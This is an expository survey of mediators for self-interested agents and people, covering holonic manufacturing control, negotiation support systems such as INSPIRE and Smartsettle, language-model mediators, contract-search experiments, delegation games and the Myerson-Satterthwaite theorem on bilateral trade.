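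Van Brussel and Valckenaers (2017), in *Design of Holonic Manufacturing Systems*, describe how the order holon chooses a production plan. It asks the product holon which operations could come next, then asks machines what would happen if it used them at a given time. After comparing several such trial runs, it reserves the machines for the plan it has chosen. The reservations lapse unless the order holon keeps renewing them, so if an order changes its plan or its software fails, the machines it no longer needs become free without their reservations being cancelled.

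An optional *staff holon* can propose a schedule for the whole factory. Order holons normally follow it, but they may deviate if it becomes unworkable or if they find a significantly better solution. Van Brussel and Valckenaers include the staff holon because good overall performance is hard to achieve when each order holon considers only its own order.

Suppose the staff holon advises an order to use a lathe at ten o'clock, and the lathe fails at nine. In PROSA, the order looks for another machine by itself. In MetaMorph II, it would depend on the machine mediator or on its list of reserves. If the staff holon itself fails, orders carry on with poorer advice or none, whereas MetaMorph II cannot assign new work without its machine mediator. This independence makes PROSA more robust, but an order can also leave the common schedule for its own benefit and take a time that another order needed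 more.

### Why few factories adopted these systems

DaimlerChrysler never built a second Production 2000+ line, although the first had met its technical goals. The line's main advantage was flexibility, but the company had to pay for the machines and conveyors up front, while the benefit depended on future changes that might not come. A line rarely made more than two or three major variants of a product at once. Cheaper lines, in which overhead gantries load the machines, gave similar productivity gains with less flexibility, and nearly all the systems DaimlerChrysler installed afterwards were of that type.

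The business case for agent systems might be better in an industry whose products change more often, but they have had little use in industry generally. A system built for one factory is often hard to transfer to another, and designs such as PROSA are difficult to compare because they apply at different levels and serve different purposes. Allocating work purely by bidding also makes it hard to predict when a particular order will be ready, which is a problem for a manager who has to promise a delivery date.

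Leitão and Restivo also point to unsolved technical problems in *An Agile and Cooperative Architecture for Distributed Manufacturing Systems*. Companies describe the same information in different ways, so messages between their agents need translation. Designers had focused on day-to-day disturbances and paid little attention to what happens when a company rebuilds the factory.

### Several sites and several companies

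A European project used a different kind of mediator for planning between factories. In *Mediator-Based Communication, Negotiation and Scheduling for Decentralised Production Management*, Seilonen, Teunis and Leitão describe software that supports planners at separate sites but leaves the decisions to them. A sales office announces an order, and the mediator passes it to suitable production sites and collects their bids. Unlike in the basic Contract Net, a site can reply with a counter-proposal. If the order is for 100 steel tubes by Friday, one site might offer 60 by Friday and another the remaining 40 by Monday, as long as the sales office has said it will accept such changes.

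The mediator's own schedules are rough and may treat an entire factory as a single resource, so it can answer customers quickly. Each site's existing software plans the details. Seilonen and colleagues planned three pilots. The first was at a maker of steel tubes with several factories and sales offices. The second was at a group of independent companies that jointly equip bakeries and had been sending each other paper checklists by fax or post. The third was at a builder of large, one-off products that wanted early warning of problems at its suppliers.

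Unlike the agents in the other cases, the bakery suppliers have separate owners. Bussmann and Schild saw no need for a second-price auction in Production 2000+ because a single authority designs all its agents, and MetaMorph II's machine mediator likewise accepts each machine's stated cost as true. An independent oven maker may overstate its costs or promise a date it will probably miss, and a mediator that only collects and compares bids cannot prevent this.

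## Negotiation support systems and automated mediators for people

A *negotiation support system* is software that helps people who negotiate for themselves and leaves the decisions to them. It can advise one party in private, for instance by scoring each offer against that party's preferences. It can give all the parties the same view of the problem, so that they see where they disagree. It can also act as a mediator and propose settlements.

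These jobs need different amounts of disclosure. A private adviser needs only its own user's preferences, while a shared view requires the parties to show each other what they want. A program that proposes settlements needs information about everyone's preferences, but it can hide each party's answers from the others.

### MEDIATOR's shared table

Jarke, Jelassi and Shakun (1985), in *MEDIATOR*, describe a system that supports a human mediator and has no connection with the factory mediators of the same name. Each party has a personal computer linked to a common database. The example is two people, such as a husband and wife, who have to agree on a car:

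1. Each person works alone with a program called PREFCALC. The user judges a small sample of cars, and the program helps turn these judgements into an additive utility function, with separate scores for fuel consumption, space, price and top speed.
2. Each person sends the result to a private section of the database, which only that person and the mediator can open.
3. The mediator merges the two sets of preferences. The merged version includes every criterion that either person uses, and someone who does not care about a criterion gives it zero weight.
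4. Both people then see one table, with a row for each car and columns for its features and its utility to each of them. Graphs show how each person values a feature, so the couple can find the source of a disagreement.

The third step can expose misunderstandings. If one person uses "space" for the room inside a car and the other for its outer size, one will want more space and the other less. The mediator then has to give the two criteria different names.

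The couple can then discuss and change their utility functions, or keep them and look for a compromise. In one compromise procedure, each person starts with a favourite car and keeps adding acceptable cars to a list until the two lists overlap. Jarke and colleagues based their examples on sessions with students and faculty. In one example, the favourites were an Opel and a Mercedes, and the lists first overlapped at the third stage, when both included the Opel.

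A *maximin* rule also chose the Opel. It rescales each person's utilities so that their worst car scores 0 and their best scores 1, then picks the car for which the lower of the two people's scores is highest. The Opel's lower score was 0.77. The mediator can also apply the Nash or Kalai-Smorodinsky solution.

A couple can usually be this open with each other safely, but two firms bargaining over a price may not be able to. In arms control talks, the parties may not even agree on the facts, so MEDIATOR also lets each side work from its own data. Jarke and colleagues described the system while they were still building it, and their sessions illustrate the method but don't compare it with unaided negotiation.

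### PERSUADER's drafts and arguments

Most decision support leaves the negotiating to people, but Sycara (1990), in *Persuasive Argumentation in Negotiation*, set out to automate it with a program called PERSUADER. The program mediates between a company and a union by negotiating separately with each (Sycara 1991, *Problem Restructuring in Negotiation*). It uses *case-based reasoning*, which means solving a new problem by adapting the solution to a similar old one.

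Sycara, in *Patching Up Old Plans*, follows the program through a dispute at Thompson Inc., a maker of airplane frames:

| Issue | Union's demand | Company's position | First draft | Proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wages | +15% | No increase | +12% | +10.5% |
| Pensions | +7% | No increase | +5% | +3.5% |
| Subcontracting | None | Unlimited | For limited periods | For limited periods, if no union member loses work |
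| Promotions and layoffs | Strict seniority | Company's own criteria | Seniority and ability | Seniority and ability |

PERSUADER first searches for contracts at Thompson's competitors and finds none, so it uses one from Baker Inc., an Oregon maker of car chassis that raised wages by 10% and pensions by 4%. It adjusts these figures to 12% and 5% to account for differences in industry and region. Baker's contract has no rule on promotions and layoffs, so PERSUADER takes one from a company that makes steel cases.

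It then checks the draft against Thompson's finances. Thompson cannot afford the package, but in a similar dispute the employer had passed the extra cost on to its customers. Buyers of airplane frames are not sensitive to price, so Thompson can do the same and the draft stands. However, Thompson has recently had losses of 3%, so a rule of thumb cuts each increase by half that figure, or 1.5 percentage points.

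Before making the proposal, PERSUADER searches for cases in which similar terms failed. It finds one in which a union complained when its employer used subcontractors instead of recalling laid-off workers, and adds a condition to prevent this.

Thompson objects to the seniority rule because many of its key employees are junior and would be the first to lose their jobs. PERSUADER tries to answer an objection with arguments before revising the contract, because a revision that satisfies the company might lose the union's consent. When it has no suitable arguments left, it looks for an earlier deadlock with the same cause. Here it finds a clause that exempts key employees from the layoff rule and lets the company decide which employees are key.

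The program accepts a revision only if it estimates that the objecting side will gain more satisfaction than the other side might lose. This rule protects the union poorly if the estimate is based on a handful of key employees and the company designates half the workforce as key.

*Persuasive Argumentation in Resolution of Collective Bargaining Impasses* (Sycara-Cyranski, 1985) explains how the PERSUADER program chooses its arguments. The program keeps a model of each side's goals and how important each goal is to that side. If a union rejects a wage offer, the program can warn that higher wages would make the company uncompetitive and lead to layoffs. This should work if the union cares more about jobs than wages. The program can also point out that similar unions have accepted the same offer.

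By default, it ranks six kinds of argument from weakest to strongest: universal principles, special circumstances such as hazardous work, prevailing practice in the industry, the party's own past contracts, its self-interest, and threats.

Sycara (1990) states in *Dispute Mediation* that the negotiations PERSUADER mediated were hypothetical. They show that the method can produce a plausible contract, but not that a real union and company would sign it. Past contracts are also an uncertain guide to fairness, since a union that was weak when it signed one may have accepted poor terms.

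### INSPIRE's scores and graphs

INSPIRE, which went into operation in July 1996, was the first negotiation support system on the Web. Users from different countries could negotiate under pseudonyms, one representing a maker of bicycle parts and the other a bicycle manufacturer. They had to agree on price, delivery, payment and the return of defective parts. The options for these four issues gave 180 possible packages (Kersten and Noronha, 1998, *Negotiation and the Web*).

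Each user first spends about fifteen minutes stating preferences. The user divides 100 points among the four issues, rates the options within each issue, and then rates several complete packages that INSPIRE selects. INSPIRE calculates the utility of each option from the package ratings by linear regression, which finds the values that fit the ratings with the smallest error. Rating whole packages may reveal priorities that the user did not express when considering the issues one at a time.

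During the talks, INSPIRE lets users add messages to their offers. It gives the user a score for every offer and graphs both sides' offers on the user's own scale. Kersten and Noronha (1997), in *Supporting International Negotiation with a WWW-Based System*, used these graphs to trace a common misunderstanding.

In one negotiation, a user called "ldias" meant his fourth offer as a concession, and it was worse for him than his third. But it was also worse for his counterpart, "misty", who thought he was hardening his position and quickly accepted before he could go further. They ended up with a deal that was worse for both of them than his third offer.

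INSPIRE works for each user separately until they agree on a deal. It then combines their utility functions and checks whether the deal is Pareto efficient. If it is not, and both users want to continue, the program shows them up to five efficient packages. After seeing such suggestions, the users ldias and misty each made one more offer and reached an efficient deal.

Users cannot change their preferences at this stage. If one of them did, a package could drop off the list of efficient deals while the other was considering it.

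### Improving a deal after it is signed

Howard Raiffa of Harvard Business School called such an improvement a *post-settlement settlement*. In *Congratulations, You Reached Agreement. Now Can You Make It Better?*, Weiss describes it as a pause between reaching an agreement and carrying it out, when the parties ask whether they can improve it.

Suppose the workshop and the buyer from the earlier examples have settled the price of the parts. Two issues remain: when the buyer pays, and when it gets a refund for faulty parts. Each firm privately gives a program these scores:

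| Option | Buyer's score | Workshop's score |
|---|---|---|
| Payment on delivery | 0 | 70 |
| Payment after 30 days | 25 | 40 |
| Payment after 60 days | 40 | 0 |
| Refund for every faulty part | 60 | 0 |
| Refund only if more than 5% are faulty | 25 | 20 |
| Refund only if more than 10% are faulty | 0 | 30 |

They sign a deal with the middle option on both issues, which is worth 25 + 25 = 50 to the buyer and 40 + 20 = 60 to the workshop. The program then adds up the scores for all nine possible packages. Only payment on delivery with a refund for every faulty part is better for both firms, worth 60 to the buyer and 70 to the workshop. The buyer loses 25 on payment but gains 35 on refunds. The workshop loses 20 on refunds but gains 30 on payment. The firms could not have found this improvement by changing one issue at a time, because every such change helps one of them and hurts the other.

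Either side can refuse the new package and keep the signed deal, so disclosing preferences is less risky, especially if only a program sees them. In an experiment in *Countering Negotiation Power Asymmetries by Using the Adjusted Winner Algorithm* (2023), people first reach their own settlement, then reveal to an algorithm preferences that they would normally hide from an opponent.

A false report can still hide a joint gain, as in the talks over fast delivery. If the workshop claims that payment on delivery is worth only 55 to it, the better package appears to give it less than the 60 it already has, so the program never suggests that package.

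### Smartsettle and sealed offers

Smartsettle, a commercial system, uses the parties' confidential preferences during the talks as well as afterwards. It grew out of research by Ernest Thiessen, a Canadian engineer, at Cornell University in the early 1990s. The parties begin with a draft agreement that has blanks for the unsettled issues. Each party privately enters the range it would consider for each blank and how it would trade one issue against another.

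The parties then exchange proposals, and the program can also generate packages. Each party secretly marks the packages it would accept. Smartsettle announces a deal only when all parties have accepted the same package, so a party that accepts alone does not reveal what it was willing to concede. If the deal is inefficient, the program can look for a package that maximizes the smallest gain any party receives. With the scores above, it would again find payment on delivery and a refund for every faulty part, which raises each firm's score by 10.

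For disputes over a single sum of money, some online services use a simpler method. Both sides submit sealed offers, and a program settles the case if the offers are close enough. Gabuthy and Marchand (2004), in *Does Resorting to Online Dispute Resolution Promote Agreements?*, tested this method over 40 rounds of bargaining and found that the settlement rule encouraged people to take aggressive positions.

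Suppose the program takes sealed offers and settles at the midpoint whenever they are no more than 100 apart. If both sides name 850, the claimant receives 850. If the claimant asks for 950 while the other side still offers 850, the claimant receives 900. But if the other side reasons the same way and offers 750, the gap is 200 and the case remains unsettled. Sealing the offers keeps concessions secret without giving either side a reason to make them.

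### Whether support led to better deals

*Using computers to realize joint gains in negotiations* (Rangaswamy and Shell, 1997) provides the clearest comparison. It tested Negotiation Assistant, a system that helped users analyse their preferences and scored their offers. In a simulated sale, 29 of the 68 pairs that used the system (43%) reached an integrative settlement, one that exploited possible trade-offs between issues, compared with 4 of the 34 pairs that negotiated face to face or by e-mail (12%).

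That is a large difference, although more than half of the supported pairs still missed the joint gains. The system also combined several kinds of help, so the comparison does not show whether the preference analysis or the structured exchange of offers caused the difference.

INSPIRE had many more users but no comparable group that negotiated without support. *Rational Inefficient Compromises in Negotiation* (Kersten and Mallory, 1998) reports that over 1,000 people negotiated through it between December 1996 and March 1998. About 59% reached a deal, and 46% of those deals were efficient. Among users with an inefficient deal, 82% did not want to improve it. Out of 100 negotiations, then, about 32 would end in an inefficient deal, and in about 26 of those the users would decline to look for a better one.

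Users still liked the system. In Kersten and Noronha's survey of the first year, 61% of respondents said they would use INSPIRE or a similar system in a real negotiation, 83% to prepare for one, and 90% for practice. These figures may be too favourable because fewer than half of the 434 people with usable records answered these questions.

The survey also shows that users' opinions are a poor measure of a feature's value. About 70% of respondents had used the graph, and most of them said it influenced their decisions. But this reported influence did not correlate significantly with their satisfaction or with the utility of their deals.

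Users also asked for more active help. INSPIRE's successor, Aspire, added software agents that give advice suited to the current stage of the negotiation (Kersten and Lo, *Aspire*).

### Why people refuse better deals

INSPIRE's users settle for inefficient deals, as many negotiators do. Kersten and Noronha (1998), in *Rational Agents, Contract Curves, and Inefficient Compromises*, note that negotiators did so more often than not in several studies. It is harder to explain why people refuse an improvement that a program has found for them. Pekka Korhonen and colleagues suggested in 1998 that people might consider the new deal unfair or distrust a computer's proposal, and that an expert or an added incentive might change their minds.

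Kersten and Mallory disagree that these people need persuading, because some of a negotiator's criteria may emerge only during the talks. Suppose an analyst asks a compassionate woman beforehand how she values each issue. The questions don't touch on compassion, so her utility function leaves it out. When she meets her opponent, she makes a generous concession, and she later declines a program's offer of a package with a higher score. Her choices go against her stated preferences but fit values she has held all along.

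Other reasons are more ordinary. Some people consider the job finished once they have a deal and want to do something else. Someone who was willing to negotiate by computer may still resent it when the computer proposes to replace an agreement that took weeks to reach.

This defence goes too far if it counts any reason a person gives afterwards as a missing issue, because every deal then becomes efficient by definition and nobody can refuse an improvement by mistake. Kersten and Mallory recognise this problem, and we cannot tell from the INSPIRE figures how many refusals were sensible. The users were also playing the parts of two imaginary companies, so they lost nothing by stopping early. People with their own money at stake might have been more interested in a better deal.

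Kersten and Mallory conclude that a support system should help people compare solutions and point out their inconsistencies, without pushing them towards a particular deal. In the parts example, such a program would ask the buyer why it prefers a package worth 50 to one worth 60. The buyer might answer that it has no cash this month, which would mean its score for payment on delivery was wrong. If it has no answer, it may want to reconsider its preference.

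### Language models as mediators

MEDIATOR, INSPIRE and Smartsettle need someone to list the issues and the parties to score them before they can calculate anything, but a language model can start from what people write in their own words. The best-known experiment with a language model as mediator is the Habermas Machine, which Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in the journal *Science* in 2024. They named it after Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher who studied how people can reach agreement through free discussion.

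Small groups of people in the United Kingdom discussed divisive political questions through the system. Each member privately wrote an opinion. One model then generated possible statements of the group's common ground, while another predicted how each member would rank them. A voting rule combined these predicted rankings to select which statements the group would see. The members ranked those statements themselves and wrote criticisms of the winner. The system used the criticisms to write revised statements, which the members then ranked.

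The experiments involved 5,734 participants. They preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and agreement within the groups rose by about eight percentage points. The main findings held in a virtual citizens' assembly with a representative sample of the British population.

The human mediators were ordinary participants with a financial incentive to write popular statements, so the result does not show that the machine could outperform a professional mediator. The participants also had little to lose by endorsing a statement, whereas an agreement in a dispute over wages or unpaid bills costs someone money.

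In *Robots in the Middle* (2024), Jinzhe Tan and colleagues gave language models 50 written dispute scenarios and had evaluators compare the models' responses with people's, without knowing which were which. The evaluators rated the models' choice of intervention as at least equal to the human one in 62% of cases, and the models' messages as at least equal in 84%. *ProMediate* (2025) simulates whole group negotiations, with language models playing the parties as well as the mediator. It measures how much the mediator increases consensus and how quickly it responds. Both studies measure a mediator's skill at intervening, but neither can show whether real disputants would settle or keep to the settlement.

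Language models can also advise the parties separately. NegoAI's *AI meets Negotiation Expertise*, a podcast by one of the researchers involved, reports that in a study of more than 120 executives, negotiators who used language models achieved individual results that were 40% to 48% better and joint outcomes that were 84% better. The podcast's summary does not fully explain these figures. If both sides' results rise by 40% to 48%, their total also rises by 40% to 48%, so the 84% must come from a different measure or comparison. The podcast also promotes the researcher's own methods for sales and procurement teams, which is another reason for caution.

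### Judging the proposed deal

Someone still has to judge whether a deal is good, however the system found it, because a high score does not prove that it is. Kersten and Noronha noticed that some INSPIRE users kept revising their preferences during the talks, apparently so that their graph would end on a high score. These revisions raised the score without improving the deal.

Experiments often avoid this difficulty by assigning preferences to the participants, as the 2023 experiment with the Adjusted Winner algorithm did. The scores are then correct by definition, so no participant can discover that they left something out.

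In MEDIATOR's car-buying example, a couple discussed their preferences and adjusted their utility functions, after which the Opel had the highest score for both of them. A program with authority to buy would have bought it, but the man, who had originally favoured the Mercedes, realised that he didn't know the Opel at all and refused it. His partner then suggested a Peugeot, which scored 0.63 for him, just below the 0.65 of the Mercedes.

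In one version of the session, the buyer accepted the Peugeot. In another, he hesitated and realised that the table had no column for a car's nationality. He wanted to give German cars some credit, so he added the criterion with a weight of 0.1. This raised the Mercedes and the Opel, both German, to 0.70 and lowered the Peugeot to 0.57. He still would not buy the Opel because of familiarity, which the table also omitted. The maximin rule selected the Opel again, and only after he ruled it out did the rule select the Peugeot, which he accepted.

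## What a mediator can and cannot do among self-interested agents

A mediator can help self-interested agents search a large set of possible contracts. Two companies negotiating a contract with 100 optional clauses, for example, have 2¹⁰⁰ possible contracts to choose from, or about 10³⁰. Neither company's agent could check them all, even to find its own favourite. A mediator can also act for agents that don't trust each other to keep a promise. In both roles, it depends on agents that will mislead it if they benefit from doing so.

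### Searching for a contract with a hundred clauses

Klein, Faratin and colleagues (2003), in *Negotiating Complex Contracts*, simulated two agents negotiating such a contract. The value of one clause depended on which others the contract included, much as a couch is worth more to a buyer who already plans to get a matching chair. Each agent's utility was

U = Σ H_ij × S_i × S_j, summed over all i and j from 1 to 100,

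where S_i is 1 if the contract includes clause i and 0 if it doesn't. H_ij is a number between −1 and 1 for having clauses i and j together. Each agent had its own random table of these numbers.

The mediator used the single-text procedure. It proposed a random contract, then added or removed one clause at a time. Both agents voted on every proposal. If both accepted, the mediator made its next change to that contract, and if either refused, it went back to the last contract both had accepted. It stopped after a fixed number of proposals.

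Klein and colleagues compared two kinds of agent. A *hill-climber* accepts a contract only if it is better for that agent than the last contract both agents accepted. An *annealer* also accepts some worse contracts, accepting a loss of L with probability e^(−L/T). The "temperature" T falls during the talks, so by the end the annealer behaves like a hill-climber. It accepts a loss of 2 about 82% of the time when T is 10, but only about 14% of the time when T is 1.

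Temporary losses can open the way to better contracts. Suppose one clause requires the workshop to hold spare stock, and another requires the buyer to send it weekly forecasts:

| Clauses in the contract | Workshop's gain | Buyer's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Spare stock only | −3 | 2 |
| Forecasts only | 1 | −2 |
| Both | 4 | 5 |

Two hill-climbers that start with neither clause stay there, because each single change hurts one of them. If the workshop's agent is an annealer, it may accept the stock clause at a loss of 3. Adding the forecasts then helps both firms.

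However, an annealer also accepts losses that never lead to anything better. If its opponent is a hill-climber, only the annealer makes sacrifices, and the contract drifts towards what the hill-climber wants. The table gives each agent's final utility as a share of the most it could have had, and their joint utility as a share of the highest possible total:

| Pairing | First agent | Second agent | Joint utility |
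|---|---|---|---|
| Two hill-climbers | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.86 |
| Two annealers | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| Hill-climber and annealer | 0.99 | 0.51 | 0.86 |

An agent does better as a hill-climber whatever its opponent does. It gets 0.99 instead of 0.84 against an annealer, and about 0.73 instead of 0.51 against another hill-climber. But if both agents hill-climb, each gets about 0.73, less than the 0.84 each would get if both annealed. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*.

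Klein and colleagues first tried to make the annealers more careful. An annealer can recognise a hill-climber by how rarely it accepts a proposal, but the difference became clear only after several hundred proposals. By then it was too late, because the agents had settled 40% to 60% of the final joint utility in the first hundred. Starting at a low temperature protected the annealer, but two such agents did only slightly better than two hill-climbers.

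In a later version, the mediator did the annealing, so the agents could remain hill-climbers. The mediator sometimes kept working on a contract that the agents had rejected. This did not work well with plain yes-or-no votes, so the agents also marked each vote as strong or weak. The mediator counted a strong acceptance as 1, a weak acceptance as 0, a weak refusal as −1 and a strong refusal as −2. It accepted any contract whose total was at least 0, so a strong acceptance could offset a weak refusal. Joint utility rose to about 99% of the maximum.

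### Exaggerated votes and the parity rule

Agents could also lie about the strength of their votes. An agent that marked all its votes as strong got 0.93 against an honest opponent, which got only 0.66. If both exaggerated, each got 0.81, compared with 0.84 if both were honest, so the dilemma returned in a milder form. Capping the number of strong votes did not remove it, because an exaggerator could save its strong votes for the end, when the other agent had none left.

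The remedy that worked was to limit how far one agent could get ahead. The mediator counted how often each agent had won a contract over the other's objection, and never let the two counts differ by more than three:

| | Opponent honest | Opponent exaggerates |
|---|---|---|
| Honest agent gets | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Exaggerating agent gets | 0.78 | 0.79 |

Honesty now gives an agent higher utility in both columns, and two honest agents still reach 98% of the best joint utility. Klein and colleagues explain that an exaggerator uses up its limited wins on contracts that barely benefit it, whereas an honest agent mostly wins when it has a lot to gain.

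This is weaker than the guarantee in a second-price auction. Klein and colleagues tested several patterns of exaggeration, including constant, occasional and last-minute lies, but they did not prove that no other lie would benefit an agent. They also used random utilities in which clauses interact only in pairs, and expected more complicated interactions to be harder to search. The method is also slow, with hill-climbers settling after about 100 proposals and annealers after about 800. Agents reveal more about their preferences with each proposal they vote on.

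### Delegating a move to a mediator

Voting on a contract is of little use if the agents might break it. Monderer and Tennenholtz (2006) studied how a mediator can help in such cases by acting, in a way specified in advance, for the agents that delegate to it.

Suppose two delivery firms each have a parcel bound for the other's area. Each firm earns 1 if neither helps the other. Delivering the other's parcel costs a firm 1 and is worth 2 to the other. If both help, both earn 2. If only one helps, it earns 0 and the other earns 3. Each firm earns more by refusing, whatever the other does, so both refuse and earn 1.

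Now add a mediator with a public rule: if both firms delegate, it has both of them help, and if only one delegates, it refuses on that firm's behalf. The table lists the first firm's earnings, then the second's:

| | Second helps | Second refuses | Second delegates |
|---|---|---|---|
| First helps | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 0, 3 |
| First refuses | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| First delegates | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |

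If the second firm delegates, the first earns 2 by delegating and at most 1 otherwise, so delegating is an equilibrium. It is also safe, because a firm that delegates never earns less than it would by refusing. Both results depend on the mediator's threat to refuse on behalf of a firm that delegates alone. If the mediator helped on behalf of every firm that delegated, a firm could refuse and earn 3 whenever its partner delegated.

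Monderer and Tennenholtz were especially interested in agreements that groups of agents cannot profitably abandon together. Without a mediator, mutual refusal is stable only if the firms act separately, since both would gain if they switched to helping together. With the mediator, mutual delegation is also stable against joint changes, because no outcome in the table gives both firms more than 2.

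Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show in *CoopEval* that the same construction works in any game with an equilibrium that is worse for every player than some other outcome. The mediator plays the better outcome if everyone delegates, and otherwise plays the original equilibrium moves for those who did. A player that stays out then faces those moves, so it cannot get more than its original payoff.

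But the old equilibrium remains. In the table, if one firm refuses, the other earns 1 whether it delegates or refuses, so both may go on refusing. Tewolde and colleagues tested how often language models overcome this problem in four games of this type. The models proposed rules for the mediator and voted on them. On a scale from 0 (everyone refuses) to 1 (everyone cooperates), six models averaged 0.07 without a mediator and 0.70 with one. Binding contracts with payments between the players did somewhat better, at 0.80.

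Scores with a mediator varied widely around the average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash scored above 0.85, while the much older GPT-4o scored 0.24, partly because it often failed to delegate. When Tewolde and colleagues simulated a population in which users switch to the models that earn more, models like GPT-4o died out and the average rose to 1.00. Selfish agents that understand the rules can therefore benefit from a mediator, but such an agent may have no one to cooperate with if the other agents are less capable.

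### The limit proved by Myerson and Satterthwaite

Every firm in the parcel example knows what each outcome is worth to the other. In the sale of parts, neither side knows the other's figure. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that even a perfectly honest mediator cannot then guarantee every worthwhile sale. Their theorem applies under these conditions:

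- One seller has a single indivisible object, and one buyer wants it.
- The seller's cost and the buyer's value are independent of each other, and each side knows only its own figure.
- Each figure can fall anywhere within a known range, and the two ranges overlap, so neither side can be sure that a sale is worthwhile.
- Both sides care only about their expected profit.

Under these conditions, no rules can meet four requirements at once. The rules must be incentive compatible and need no money from outside. They must give each side an expected profit of at least zero, whatever its value or cost, or it would not take part. They must also bring about a sale whenever the buyer's value exceeds the seller's cost. By the revelation principle, the result covers every kind of haggling as well as direct reports to a mediator.

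The textbook chapter *18.2 Myerson-Satterthwaite Theorem* gives a short proof for a simple case, in which the value v and the cost c are each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Suppose a mediator arranges a sale whenever v exceeds c. A buyer with value v then gets the object with probability v, because that is the chance that c is less than v.

A buyer whose value is slightly higher, v + d, could pretend that its value is v. It would get the object as often as a buyer with value v and pay the same on average, but each purchase would be worth d more to it, so its expected profit would be higher by d × v. Reporting its true value must give it at least as much profit as pretending. The buyer's expected profit must therefore grow at a rate of at least v as its value rises. Since this profit cannot be below zero when the value is zero, it must be at least v²/2 when the value is v.

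The average of v²/2 between 0 and 1 is 1/6. The same argument shows that the seller also needs an average profit of 1/6 to report its cost honestly. Together they need 1/3, but the average gain from all worthwhile sales is only 1/6, so the mediator is 1/6 short.

Myerson and Satterthwaite calculated this shortfall for other cases too. For each number t in the overlap between the two ranges, they multiplied the probability that the cost is below t by the probability that the value is above t, then integrated over the overlap. The result is positive whenever the ranges overlap, so the payments needed to keep both sides honest always exceed what the sales bring in.

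### How much of the gain is within reach

If some worthwhile sales have to fail, the best rules block those with the smallest gains. In the 0-to-1 example, Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that the best feasible rule allows a sale only when the value exceeds the cost by at least 1/4. This rule prevents about 44% of worthwhile sales but keeps about 84% of the possible gains. A gap of x between value and cost occurs with density 1 − x, so the average gain is the integral of x(1 − x) from 1/4 to 1, which is 9/64, compared with 1/6 if every worthwhile sale happened.

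A simple game that Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson had already studied reaches this result. Both sides name a price at the same moment, and if the buyer's price is higher, they trade at the average of the two. In equilibrium, a seller with cost c asks for 2c/3 + 1/4 and a buyer with value v offers 2v/3 + 1/12.

In the parts example, suppose each firm thinks the other's cost or value is equally likely to be any figure from 0 to 100. The workshop, with a cost of 60, asks for 65. The buyer, with a value of 100, offers 75, and they trade at 70. If the batch were worth only 80 to the buyer, it would offer about 61.70 and the sale would fail, although it would have created a gain of 20. A mediator could instead ask both firms for their true figures and apply the same prices, but it could not make that sale happen without giving the firms a reason to lie in other sales.

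The loss can be larger than 16%. *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) proved that the best feasible rule always captures at least half of the possible gains, and in some cases barely more. Earlier work had placed the worst-case share between 32% and 74%. *Second-Best Trade Is Half Efficient in Multidimensional Markets* (2026) extends the guarantee of one half to a broad class of larger markets.

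The best rule depends on how likely each possible cost and value is, which a mediator may not know exactly. Setting a fixed price requires much less information. According to *Robustness in Mechanism Design* (2026), any price between the seller's median cost and the buyer's median value captures at least half of the possible gains, as long as the median cost is no higher than the median value. In the 0-to-1 example, a fixed price of 1/2 captures 1/8, or 75% of the possible gains. Neither side has a figure to misreport, since each only accepts or rejects the price. But a fixed price of 50 would lose the sale between the workshop and the buyer, because the workshop's cost is 60.

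The problem shrinks as the number of traders grows. A 1992 rule for markets with many buyers and sellers loses at most one worthwhile trade, the least valuable one. With k worthwhile trades, it therefore secures at least 1 − 1/k of the gains, or at least 90% with ten trades.

### When every worthwhile sale becomes possible

An outside subsidy removes the limit. In the 0-to-1 example, the mediator could charge the buyer the seller's cost and pay the seller the buyer's value. For the parts, the buyer would pay 60, the workshop would receive 100, and the mediator would cover the difference of 40. Each side would get the whole gain from the sale, so neither could profit by misreporting. The subsidy would average 1/6, all of it going to the traders, but it would raise the average gain by only 1/6 − 9/64, or about 0.026, over the best rule that needs no subsidy. An outsider would therefore pay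 over six times as much as the extra sales are worth.

No subsidy is needed if the two sides know in advance that some price will suit both. If the workshop's cost is certain to be at most 60 and the buyer's value is certain to be at least 70, a fixed price of 65 always works, even if the two know nothing else about each other. The theorem applies only when the possible costs and values overlap.

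Even then, the limit can disappear if only a few costs and values are possible. In an example from Myerson and Satterthwaite, the seller's cost is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's value is either 0 or 3. A sale is worthwhile only when the cost is 1 and the value is 3, and a fixed price of 2 produces a sale in that case. But the limit returns if the figures in between have even a small chance of occurring.

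### An independent market for contracting agents

The theory takes it for granted that the mediator is honest, keeps secrets and has its decisions obeyed. Collins, Jamison and colleagues (1997), in *A Market Architecture for Multi-Agent Contracting*, worked out at the University of Minnesota what a real system would need to meet these conditions. Earlier contracting protocols had agents deal with each other directly. The Minnesota design places an independent market between them, with three levels:

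- An *exchange* contains many markets and provides services they all need, such as identity checks, secure payment and records of past reliability.
- A *market* covers one line of business, such as printing. It defines the terms that agents use, the kinds of negotiation it allows, and a register of suppliers.
- A *session* handles one transaction from the first call for bids to the final payment.

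In the example, a small software company wants 1,000 boxed copies of a program. Its agent opens sessions in markets for printing, digital media, and packaging and shipping, then calls for bids on each task. Each bid gives a price for a group of tasks and for every task in it, so the agent can accept part of a bid without further haggling.

*Neutrality.* A second-price auction encourages honest bids only if the bidders trust whoever runs it. Suppose a customer runs the auction and three printers bid 18, 20 and 23. The lowest bidder wins and is owed the second-lowest bid, 20, but the customer could invent a bid of 18.50 and pay that instead. Printers that expected this would stop bidding their true costs. In the Minnesota design, the session can act as the auctioneer. It also tells every supplier the same rules, time-stamps messages, and holds sealed bids until the deadline. Factory mediators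 could do without most of these safeguards because one company owned all the agents.

*Secrecy.* Each participant has a *proxy*, a program inside the session that acts for it and stores its private data where the other participants' proxies cannot read them. A leak would cost the workshop money. Under the best trading rule for the parts, honest reports of 60 from the workshop and 100 from the buyer lead to a price of 70. If the buyer's agent learned the workshop's figure, it could claim a value of 85, the lowest that still allows a sale, and pay only 65.

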